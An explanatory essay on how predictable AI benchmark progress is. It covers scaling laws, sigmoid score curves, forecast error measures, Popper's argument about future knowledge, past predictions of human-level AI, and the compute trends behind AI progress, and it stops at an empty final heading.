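# Is AI progress inherently unpredictable? The arguments and the record of predicting benchmark performance

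## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is scored

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating what future AI systems will be able to do before anyone has built or tested them. Companies use it to decide whether a very expensive training run is worth starting. Governments and safety researchers want it so that they have some notice before a system can, for example, break into computer networks on its own. People disagree about whether it works. Much of the disagreement comes from treating several questions as one, so it helps to define the terms first.

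### Benchmarks, compute and loss

Most of the evidence concerns language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer questions or write code. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, answered 70.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

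A score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and prompts during the test. A forecast therefore needs to specify the harness. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The model solved about 33% of them in the paper's own simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

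*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the top models score near the maximum on most benchmarks within months or years of release, after which those benchmarks can't separate a good model from a better one. Very hard benchmarks can't separate weak models, because they all score zero. These limits have led to interest in general measures, which combine scores from many tasks or benchmarks. Ho and colleagues built one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and the same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated general measure. The method assumes that one number can represent everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, but use it because it is simple and seems to work.

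Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimate. Processing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Working out how to correct those parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND operations.

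Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 1.92 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 15%.

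### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or sometimes performance, to model size, data or training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^α

Here C is training compute, C₀ is a constant, and α is about 0.05 when the developer uses the compute efficiently. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which is the main reason people think forecasting might be possible here.

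The curve can't go on like this forever, because text contains real randomness and no model can predict all of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The term with N is the penalty for finite model size, and the term with D is the penalty for a finite amount of training text. They trained over 400 models to fit the formula, then used it to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered their fitted values to more decimal places: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.339, B = 410.7 and β = 0.285. With these values, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92. With ten times the compute, spread evenly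 over parameters and tokens, the loss falls to about 1.85.

The typical probability of the right next token has gone from about 15% to about 16%, which matters little to people outside a laboratory. They care about downstream tasks, the tasks a model faces after training, such as passing an exam or fixing a bug. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Part of the difficulty comes from the scoring. A multiple-choice question can be scored by the probability the model gives to the right answer, by that probability relative to those of the wrong options, or by whether the model ranks the right option first. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that each step from the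 first of these measures to the last weakens the correlation between score and compute.

### Several questions in one

"Is AI progress predictable?" can mean any of these:

- What loss will the next model reach?
- What will it score on a general measure, or on average over many tasks?
- What will it score on one particular task?
- On what date will some model first reach a given score?
- What will the systems do to the world, for example to jobs or to security?

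Someone can answer one of these questions well and the next one badly. For example, a developer may be able to predict a model's loss to within a percent but have no idea whether the model will be able to do three-digit multiplication. The worry about emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, is mostly about scores on particular tasks.

A forecast that looks precise as a score can look vague as a date. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best systems would reach 87% on SWE-Bench Verified by January 2026 and 90% around March 2026. Their 95% interval for the 90% date ran from October 2025 to September 2027, almost two years, although 90% is only three points above 87%. The forecast curve is nearly flat at these scores, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the date.

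Predicting AI's effects on the world is different from predicting benchmark scores. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which tries to formalize the whole subject of AI prediction, gives as examples the hours a coding assistant will save a software firm over six months and how dependent a person will become on a chatbot after long use. These effects depend on what people do, and even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would leave them mostly uncertain.

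The data used to make a prediction matter just as much. A developer can train a series of small models in the same way as the planned large one and extend the curve. This is the cleanest method, but outsiders can't use it. They can instead collect published models from many developers and relate scores to training compute, though these models also differ in data and training method, and the compute figures for most leading models are no longer public. Outsiders can also plot scores against release dates. The release date is a proxy for the combined effect of growing compute and better algorithms, so anyone who forecasts from it assumes that both trends will continue at their past rates.

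How far ahead a prediction looks can also be measured in two ways, by compute and by calendar time. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, but it made the prediction shortly after the training run had started, so the prediction was long-range in compute and short-range in time. A short horizon here means up to about a year or two, or about a factor of ten in compute.

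*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also points out that predictability is relative to the predictor, because things can look random until someone finds the pattern. If nobody foresaw an ability, that is decent evidence that the methods people were using couldn't predict it, but much weaker evidence that no method could have.

### The S-shaped curve

Scores on most benchmarks run from 0% to 100%, so they can't follow a straight line for long. The usual assumption is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

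score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(x − d)))

Here x can be the logarithm of training compute, the release date or a general measure of ability. The benchmark's difficulty, d, is on the same scale as x, and the score is 50% when x equals d. The slope a is large if the tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a small range of x.

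The logit turns the S into a straight line. It is the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(score) = ln(score/(1 − score)) = a(x − d)

A gain of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. What that does to the score depends entirely on the starting point:

| Score before | Score after a gain of one logit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 5% | 3 |
| 40% | about 64% | 24 |
| 95% | about 98% | 3 |

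If a series of models starts at 2% and gains exactly one logit each year, its scores run 2, 5, 13, 29, 53, 75, 89, 96 and 98%. Anyone following this benchmark in the news would report a couple of years of slow progress, then a breakthrough, then a plateau, even though the underlying improvement was steady.

But this makes the future easy to predict only if you already know a and d, and data from the bottom of the curve barely constrain either. On a benchmark of 100 questions, going from 2% to 5% means three more correct answers, which could be luck, and many different sigmoids fit a handful of scores near zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, since almost all of the scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

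On four-option questions, the curve should start at 25%, the score a model gets by guessing at random. It may level off below 100% if the answer key contains errors.

### Measuring the error

Suppose a forecaster predicts the scores of four successive models and misses by 2, 2, 2 and 10 percentage points. The mean absolute error is the plain average of the misses, 4 points. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, about 5.3 points. It is higher because squaring gives the one big miss more weight.

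Neither number is good or bad by itself. R² tries to fix this by comparing the errors with the spread of the actual scores. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances of the scores from their own average. Perfect predictions give 1, always predicting the average gives 0, and anything worse than that is negative. The other remedy is a naive baseline, a forecast that takes no skill, such as "the next model will score the same as the last one". Here is the same forecaster, with the same four misses, on two invented benchmarks:

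| | Scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 (previous model: 30) | Scores of 62, 64, 66, 68 (previous model: 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's mean absolute error | 4 | 4 |
| Forecaster's RMSE | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| R² | 0.78 | −4.6 |
| Mean absolute error of "same as the last one" | 10 | 2 |

On the first benchmark the forecaster clearly knows something. On the second, anyone would do better by ignoring the forecast.

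Published work often doesn't compare its forecasts with a naive forecast of no change. Pimpale and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.082, or roughly 8 points, for the best of their six methods, but their main comparison includes only those six. An error of 8 points is impressive if scores rose by 40 over the period, but useless if they rose by 5, because a forecast of no change would then have been more accurate.

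R² can be misleadingly high when there are few data points. Ho and colleagues tried to predict models' time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete) from various scores. Their general measure gave an R² of 0.85. A single benchmark of hard mathematics gave 0.97, but that result used only about ten models, and they warn against reading much into it. Some other benchmarks gave negative R² values.

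Forecasts of yes-or-no events need a different measure, commonly the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who always gives heads a 70% chance will average 0.21, and one who always says 50% will average 0.25. No forecaster can expect to score better than 0.21 without information about individual flips, because the remaining error comes from the coin's randomness.

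### Fits, back-tests and recorded forecasts

All of these measures can describe a fit, a back-test or a recorded forecast, which are quite different achievements. A fit is a curve drawn through known results. In a back-test, the analyst fits the curve only to earlier or smaller models, then checks it against later or larger ones whose results are also known. A recorded forecast is a prediction that someone wrote down before the result existed.

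A formula's good fit to existing data is weak evidence that it will predict the results of larger runs. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) took data from Hoffmann and colleagues' own experiments and fitted the Chinchilla formula to all of it. The formula matched the data well, up to the largest models. They then fitted it to the smaller runs alone and used it to predict the larger ones, leaving a fifty-fold gap in compute. It matched the larger runs less well than before, and the predictions got worse as the gap widened.

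One reason is that very different curves can fit the same points almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed an artificial data set with two fits that are both within 1% of the best possible. Extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run in the data, these fits disagree by a factor of about 75 on the compute needed to reach a certain loss. On four real data sets, they found fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure returned, and these disagreed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the search procedure stops short of the best fit. Better software would reduce the spread, but the artificial case shows that it would not eliminate it.

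A back-test is an improvement because the curve's predictions can turn out wrong, but it is still weaker than a recorded forecast because the analyst already knows the results. Pimpale and colleagues tried six methods on the same 38 models, and the best of the six will look somewhat better than it is because luck affects which method comes out ahead. Hindsight can also influence, even unintentionally, the choice of a sigmoid and the choice of benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that people were still using, which tend to be the ones where models had been making progress. Their test windows were also short, some only two months, so the back-test provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of a year or more.

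Writing the prediction down before the result is known removes most of this problem. OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, before training had finished. But outsiders learned of the predictions and the results from the same document, so they have to take the order of events on trust. Pimpale and colleagues published their predictions for January 2026 eleven months ahead, so anyone could later check them against the results.

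A forecast also has to be narrow enough that it could turn out wrong. One forecast for when AI systems would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, gave December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval probably reflects what the forecasters knew, but it is so wide that hardly any date within it would be surprising.

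## Why AI progress is widely thought to be unforecastable

People who say that nobody can forecast AI progress might mean that new abilities keep surprising developers, or that nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it. They might also be thinking of rare inventions, the poor record of predictions about human-level AI, or how a few companies' decisions can change the course of progress. These arguments concern different quantities, and some of them, even if correct, would barely affect a prediction of next year's benchmark scores.

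### Developers have been surprised

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, a company that builds AI systems, made the best-known version of the argument from surprise in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They accept that loss falls predictably as models grow, and that larger models tend to do better on average across many tasks, but they think nobody can predict which specific abilities a model will have. They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the temperature on one day.

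The two claims are compatible because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any single task makes up very little of that text. A model could go from getting nearly all three-digit sums wrong to getting most of them right, and its loss would hardly change.

They give three examples, each from a different family of models:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | under 1% below 6 billion parameters; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
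| MMLU (DeepMind's Gopher) | under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (a Google model) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

Anyone who had seen only the small GPT-3 models would have had no reason to expect a larger one to score 80% on addition. Ganguli and colleagues consider this a problem for safety testing because dangerous abilities could appear in the same way.

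But people drew these curves after the results were in, so they aren't failed forecasts. The full Gopher is also more than 40 times larger than the models that scored under 30%, and across a gap that wide, even smooth improvement would look like a jump. In the addition example, the 13-billion-parameter model did give some warning, because going from 1% to 8% covers more than a third of the distance from 1% to 80% on the logit scale. The Google result is only a seven-point gain after a long flat stretch, which is roughly what the bottom of a sigmoid looks like.

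So the examples support the narrower claim that sufficiently small models can be useless for predicting performance on some tasks. Experiments are needed to determine how common this is and whether better measurements would help. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected many more cases, which they called "emergent abilities", and researchers have argued about them ever since.

Ganguli and colleagues also argue that language models may have abilities nobody has thought to look for, because the models accept any input. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues were also surprised to find that language models could act as simple recommendation systems with hardly any relevant training data, and that larger models did this better. A forecaster could correctly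 predict the score on every existing benchmark and still miss an ability like that. This seriously limits what anyone can learn about risk from benchmark forecasts, but it doesn't make the forecasts inaccurate.

### Nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries today

The philosopher Karl Popper offered a much more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found the laws by which history unfolds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the steps, of which the first three matter here:

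1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself. If someone could state a future discovery today, it would already have been discovered. McDonough illustrates the conclusion with Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from trends in population and resources. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food, and that knowledge made his prediction wrong.

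To anyone who accepts this, AI looks like the hardest possible case to predict, because AI research more or less is the growth of knowledge, while food production depends only partly on new knowledge.

The argument only rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, though, and a benchmark forecast doesn't include that content. Someone can predict that the best model will go from 60% to 75% on a coding benchmark next year without knowing which training method will produce the gain. Similarly, the editor of a mathematics journal can estimate how many papers will arrive next year without knowing how to prove any of the theorems in them.

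Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. This argument has the same limit. A machine that could work out tomorrow's results today would have produced them today, but estimating how many results there will be doesn't require working out what they are.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a blunter objection. If future knowledge means knowledge that people don't have yet, then nobody has it now by definition, but the definition doesn't establish that there will be any such knowledge. The piece grants that there will probably be a great deal, because there always has been, but that is a conjecture from experience rather than a proof.

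This shows only that predicting the rate of AI progress is logically possible, not that the rate is predictable. Popper himself accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

His distinction between laws and trends is more awkward for AI forecasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a law supports predictions of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". A trend only describes a particular period of history, and it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Technical progress was one of Popper's examples of a trend. He accepted that trends can be useful to know about, but thought a trend had to be explained before anyone could base an unconditional prediction on it.

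A plot of the best benchmark score against the date is a trend in this sense. A scaling law is closer to the "if X, then Y" form, where X is model size and the amount of training text, and Y is loss. It isn't a universal law, since a different training method can change the fitted constants. Popper thought long-range prophecy was possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system. But a developer who trains a series of models by one recipe comes much closer to meeting those conditions than the AI industry as a whole.

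### Progress may depend on a few inventions

Even if the rate of progress is the sort of thing people can predict, it might be too irregular to predict well. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) distinguishes grind (progress through a lot of work and money) from insight (progress through new ideas). People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games often come out late, but the announced dates are rarely absurd, even though making a game takes plenty of creative work. Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, reflects the averaged efforts of many engineers in many fields.

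Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom try to forecast when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture, even though they know what they want to prove. With AI, nobody knows which ideas are missing. The date of the next big invention is unpredictable, and therefore so is the amount of progress in any period that might include one.

How much this matters depends on the size of the steps. If all progress came from big inventions that arrived at random, on average once every three years, a two-year period would have about a 51% chance of no invention, a 34% chance of one and a 14% chance of two or more. Even someone who knew the average rate exactly couldn't give a useful two-year forecast. If the same average progress came instead from 20 small improvements a year, also arriving at random, a two-year period would have 40 on average, and about two times in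 three the number would be between 34 and 46. A forecaster would typically be within about 16% of the right answer without knowing what any of the improvements would be.

AI progress presumably contains some of each. People usually cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a recent change that forecasters extending trends didn't foresee.

A forecast that assumes no big inventions is also more likely to be wrong the longer the period it covers. If big inventions come once every three years on average, the chance of at least one is 28% in the next year and 96% in the next ten years.

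Armstrong and Sotala warn against believing a forecast merely because it treats AI as grind, meaning work that requires no new ideas. They criticize people who calculate when computers will match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second, and give that as the date for human-level AI. This works only if no new ideas are necessary, which they often don't show. Forecasting a benchmark one year ahead requires only the weaker assumption that no new idea will push the score far off its trend within the year. That assumption will sometimes be false, but past scores can show how often.

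### Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record

Armstrong and Sotala's paper is better known for its data, a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. That is soon enough to make the work sound important, but far enough away that the predictor probably won't face consequences for being wrong.

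They also reported that the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like the 15 predictions that had already failed. Neither comparison holds up. If both did, they would suggest that experts know nothing relevant and that people are repeating the mistakes of the 1960s.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. They thought one column identified experts, but it recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, for instance, a model or an argument. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree this was a mistake.

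Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by field. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, but the groups no longer look alike. This difference doesn't show that any group is accurate, since people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

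*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a subtler problem with the comparison to failed predictions. By any given date, short predictions have had more opportunity to fail than long ones. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people said that human-level AI was 10, 20 and 30 years away. By 2011, all of the 10-year predictions have failed, but only the 1980 group's 30-year predictions have. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions and only a sixth are 30-year ones, even though each group made the same mix of predictions. A match between the failed predictions and the whole set is therefore evidence that recent predictions differ from old ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. When AI Impacts compared predictions from before and after 2000 directly, they looked similar, but most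 were made within twenty years of one another.

The database also overrepresents people who like making public predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 predictions, which leaves out duplicates and other unsuitable entries. Surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than these public predictions. Early public predictions were also sooner than survey answers. All six from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, while the median answer in an early survey of 63 researchers was 50 years. However, that survey apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years.

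Even so, people have disagreed enormously, and the confident early predictions were wrong. Forecasts of such dates are also still unstable. The median date in one large survey of experts moved 13 years closer in a single year, to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked.

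But the date of human-level AI is one of the hardest things to forecast. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research into when experts perform well, and the most important condition was quick feedback. It also helps if the task repeats, if people can analyse it objectively and break it into parts, and if they have models to assist them. People predicting human-level AI get no feedback for decades, and the event happens at most once, whereas people predicting benchmark scores learn within months whether they were right and can try again on the next model. The failure of the old predictions is therefore very weak evidence that benchmark forecasts are bad, though this doesn't prove that they're good.

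### People's choices change the outcome

A small number of companies decide how much to spend on the next training run, when to start it and whether to release the result. Governments can restrict any of this. A forecast of what will happen by a certain date is therefore partly a forecast of decisions that people haven't made yet.

The forecast can even influence those decisions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere points out that if forecasters assign a high probability to some disaster, people may take precautions that prevent it. Forecasters could instead estimate how likely the disaster would be if nobody acted, but that estimate can't be scored once people have acted.

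Uncertainty about spending affects some forecasts more than others. A developer who predicts a score from training compute treats spending as an input. If the developer spends half as much, the prediction comes from a different point on the same curve, which might still be perfectly accurate. Forecasts by date are more exposed because they assume steady growth in spending.

Even so, a short interruption adds only a limited error to a forecast. Suppose the best model gains one logit a year on a benchmark, and every developer stops work for three months. Each score then arrives three months late. On the forecast date, the best model's score is a quarter of a logit below the forecast, which is about 6 percentage points if the forecast was near 50% and about 1 point if it was near 95%. If only one developer stops, the best score may not change at all, because its competitors carry on. A pause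 of several years or a sudden collapse in investment would cause much larger errors.

Release decisions also make forecasting harder. If a company keeps its strongest model private, the best published score will be lower than the best score achieved. Forecasters can address this by specifying which of the two they are predicting.

Sarma and colleagues recommend making forecasts conditional, for example by asking how capabilities would develop under different levels of investment or different diplomatic choices. Such forecasts are more useful to a government than a single date, but someone still has to predict which condition will hold, and the forecasts for the other conditions can't be tested. For forecasts of a year or so, the relevant choices are at least partly visible in advance, because companies have to commit money to chips and data centres before they can use them.

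### What data can settle

Most of these writers believe something weaker than the popular claim that AI progress is unforecastable. Ganguli and colleagues think general performance improves predictably. Sarma and colleagues call the infrastructure for AGI forecasting immature, partly because so few forecasts can be checked yet, but they consider trends in compute and scaling laws informative. Sempere is more pessimistic. He suspects that forecasters aren't considering the correct hypothesis about AI's future, much as observers generally failed to predict the rise of large language models. But he also thinks that replacing forecasting with something like scenario planning could be worse, because scenarios may assume even more about the future.

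Some obstacles to forecasting AI progress are matters of principle that no evidence will remove. Others are inferred from how AI progress has behaved, and may turn out to apply to one benchmark but not another.

| What supposedly can't be predicted | Principle or data? | Evidence that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The content of a future discovery | Principle | None |
| The score on a test that nobody has thought of | Principle, because a forecast needs a defined target | None, although writing new tests makes the gap smaller |
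| The score on one particular task | Data | Accurate predictions from smaller or earlier models |
| The rate of progress on a general measure | Data | Trends that continue after someone extends them |
| The date of the next big invention | Data, but with few cases | A regular spacing between past inventions |
| The date of human-level AI | Data, once people agree on a definition | Predictions that converge on the right date well in advance |
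| What would have happened if people had chosen differently | Principle, because only one course of events occurs | Only indirect evidence, from similar cases where people chose differently |

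## Why general measures should be predictable over short horizons

A home insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but it has a good idea of how many will. Forecasters of general measures similarly hope to predict a total even though they can't predict its parts. Insurers can still get the total badly wrong, because one wildfire can destroy a thousand houses.

### Averaging cancels errors

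Suppose someone forecasts the scores on n tasks and doesn't tend to guess too high or too low. Let s be the typical (root-mean-square) error on one task, and let r be the correlation between the errors on any two tasks. If r is 0, a miss on one task gives no clue about the others, and if r is 1, the forecaster misses every task by the same amount.

The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n terms for the tasks themselves, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) terms for pairs of tasks, each worth rs². The expected squared error of the average is therefore

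[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²]/n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

More tasks shrink the second term inside the brackets but don't change the first. With 100 tasks and a typical error of 20 points on each, the average is off by 2 points if the errors are independent, and by about 9 if the correlation between them is 0.2.

| Correlation between errors | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 points | 2.0 | 0 |
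| 0.05 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 14.2 | 14.1 |

If forecast errors have a correlation of 0.2 across tasks, a hundred tasks are equivalent to about five independent ones. Errors in AI forecasts are surely correlated to some extent. If the leading company releases its next model six months late, all of its scores will be lower than expected on the forecast date. If someone finds a better way to train models to reason, scores in mathematics, science and coding may all be higher.

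In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) generally predicted average error across tasks more accurately than error on individual tasks. They used small models to predict the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much compute to train as the small ones together, and did this for three collections of training text. Their predictions of the error rate averaged over 17 tasks were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of its true value. Their predictions for four individual tasks were off by about 2% to 82%, with a median of about 17%.

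But when they left out the largest of the six models behind one of these predictions, the error in the predicted average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The fitted curve was wrong, and averaging over tasks can't correct that. They had also picked the 17 tasks because a small model already scored at least 10 points above chance on them, although they report that adding harder tasks doesn't invalidate the result.

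Averaging can also smooth out sudden jumps. Suppose ten tasks each jump from 0% to 100%, the first when a model's ability reaches 1, the next at 2, and so on up to 10. Progress on each task is sudden, but the average rises steadily by 10 points for each unit of ability. The average is smooth only if the tasks' difficulties are spread out. If eight of the ten tasks become possible at about the same level of ability, the average jumps too.

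### One factor drives most scores

Models that are unusually good at mathematics tend to be good at coding and science questions too. Across published models, a single factor explains most of the variation in scores, so one number can summarize a model fairly well. The research group Epoch AI reports that its Epoch Capabilities Index predicts benchmark performance well.

If this is right, a forecaster needs to predict only how fast that one number will rise, and can then use each benchmark's difficulty and slope to convert it into a score. Past values of the number are also easier to measure than past performance on any one benchmark, because every benchmark provides a separate reading of it.

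However, a common factor also makes errors correlated, which weakens the argument from averaging. The error on each task has a shared part and a task-specific part. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, the shared part is typically 8.9 points and the task-specific part 17.9. Averaging removes only the task-specific part. If the common factor rose erratically, the predictions for all tasks would be wrong together, and a broad index would be no easier to predict than a narrow one. The case for general measures therefore needs a reason to expect the common factor to rise steadily.

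The factor also summarizes existing models. A new training method might greatly improve models' mathematics but not their writing. The index would then rise by an amount that depends on how many mathematics benchmarks it contains.

### Inputs grow steadily

One reason to expect a steady rise is that compute, the main input to AI progress, has risen steadily. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold a year.

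Scores on general measures tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so even a fairly large error in predicting compute causes only a small error in predicting the score. Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow fivefold over the next year and add 10 points to a general measure. If compute grew fourfold instead, the gain would be 8.6 points, and if it grew sixfold, the gain would be 11.1 points.

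Companies also have to commit to this growth in advance. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, and Epoch AI expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The biggest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that part of this spending pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity. Outsiders can therefore see much of the computing power planned for the next year.

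It's less clear how much of that power will go into training. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that a leading training run uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it is under way. A company could train a model twice or half as large as the trend implies without changing any construction plans. The trend in training compute has also become harder to check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models are limited after early 2025.

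Some inputs have grown erratically even in the past few years. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023, but has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024. Performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but it was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

And steady inputs only produce steady scores if compute mostly drives progress. *AI in 2030* argues that it does, because the most important new methods have been general ones that let developers use more compute, and because researchers seem to need compute to find new methods. But the report calls this a key uncertainty. If good ideas don't depend much on compute, progress could be faster than the compute trend suggests.

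### Many small improvements add up

New ideas could still produce a smooth trend if there are enough of them and none is too large. The calculation in the previous section assumed twenty small improvements a year, all the same size. Allowing their sizes to vary is more realistic, but it also shows the weakness of the argument, because a single large improvement could disrupt the trend.

Suppose fifty improvements contribute to next year's models. Each adds 0.02 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Together they add 1 logit on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.14, which is about 3.5 percentage points for a score near 50%.

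Adding one possible invention, with a 20% chance of arriving and a gain of half a logit if it does, raises the standard deviation from 0.14 to about 0.24 logits. That invention contributes twice as much variance as the other fifty improvements combined. The argument therefore depends on how often improvements of that size arrive, which can't be inferred from the number of small ones.

Other technologies also improve through many separate innovations, and there are long records of their costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper, including transistors, solar panels, many industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. For each year, they took the six most recent annual costs up to that year, calculated the average rate of decline and assumed that it would continue. This produced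 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead.

Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

Here y is the logarithm of the cost and μ is its usual yearly change. A shock in one year isn't undone in the next, so each year's improvement starts from the previous year's cost.

The forecasts used no information about why costs were falling. Even so, the errors grew with time as the model implies, and extreme errors were rare. Some trends broke, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that the breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to eleven years ahead, but at longer horizons progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

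Some of their findings are less encouraging for predicting AI. The squared errors were about twice as large as they would have been with independent yearly shocks, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year with a typical shock of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale, while American milk became about 2% cheaper a year with a typical shock of 0.02. If AI follows this pattern, its trend should be noisy.

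The test also somewhat favored the method, because Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies without a clear decline in cost. They judged this from the whole record, which someone forecasting at the time wouldn't have had. The test is decent evidence that trends can persist when nobody understands their causes, but much weaker evidence about how accurate an AI forecast will be.

### Why the horizon matters

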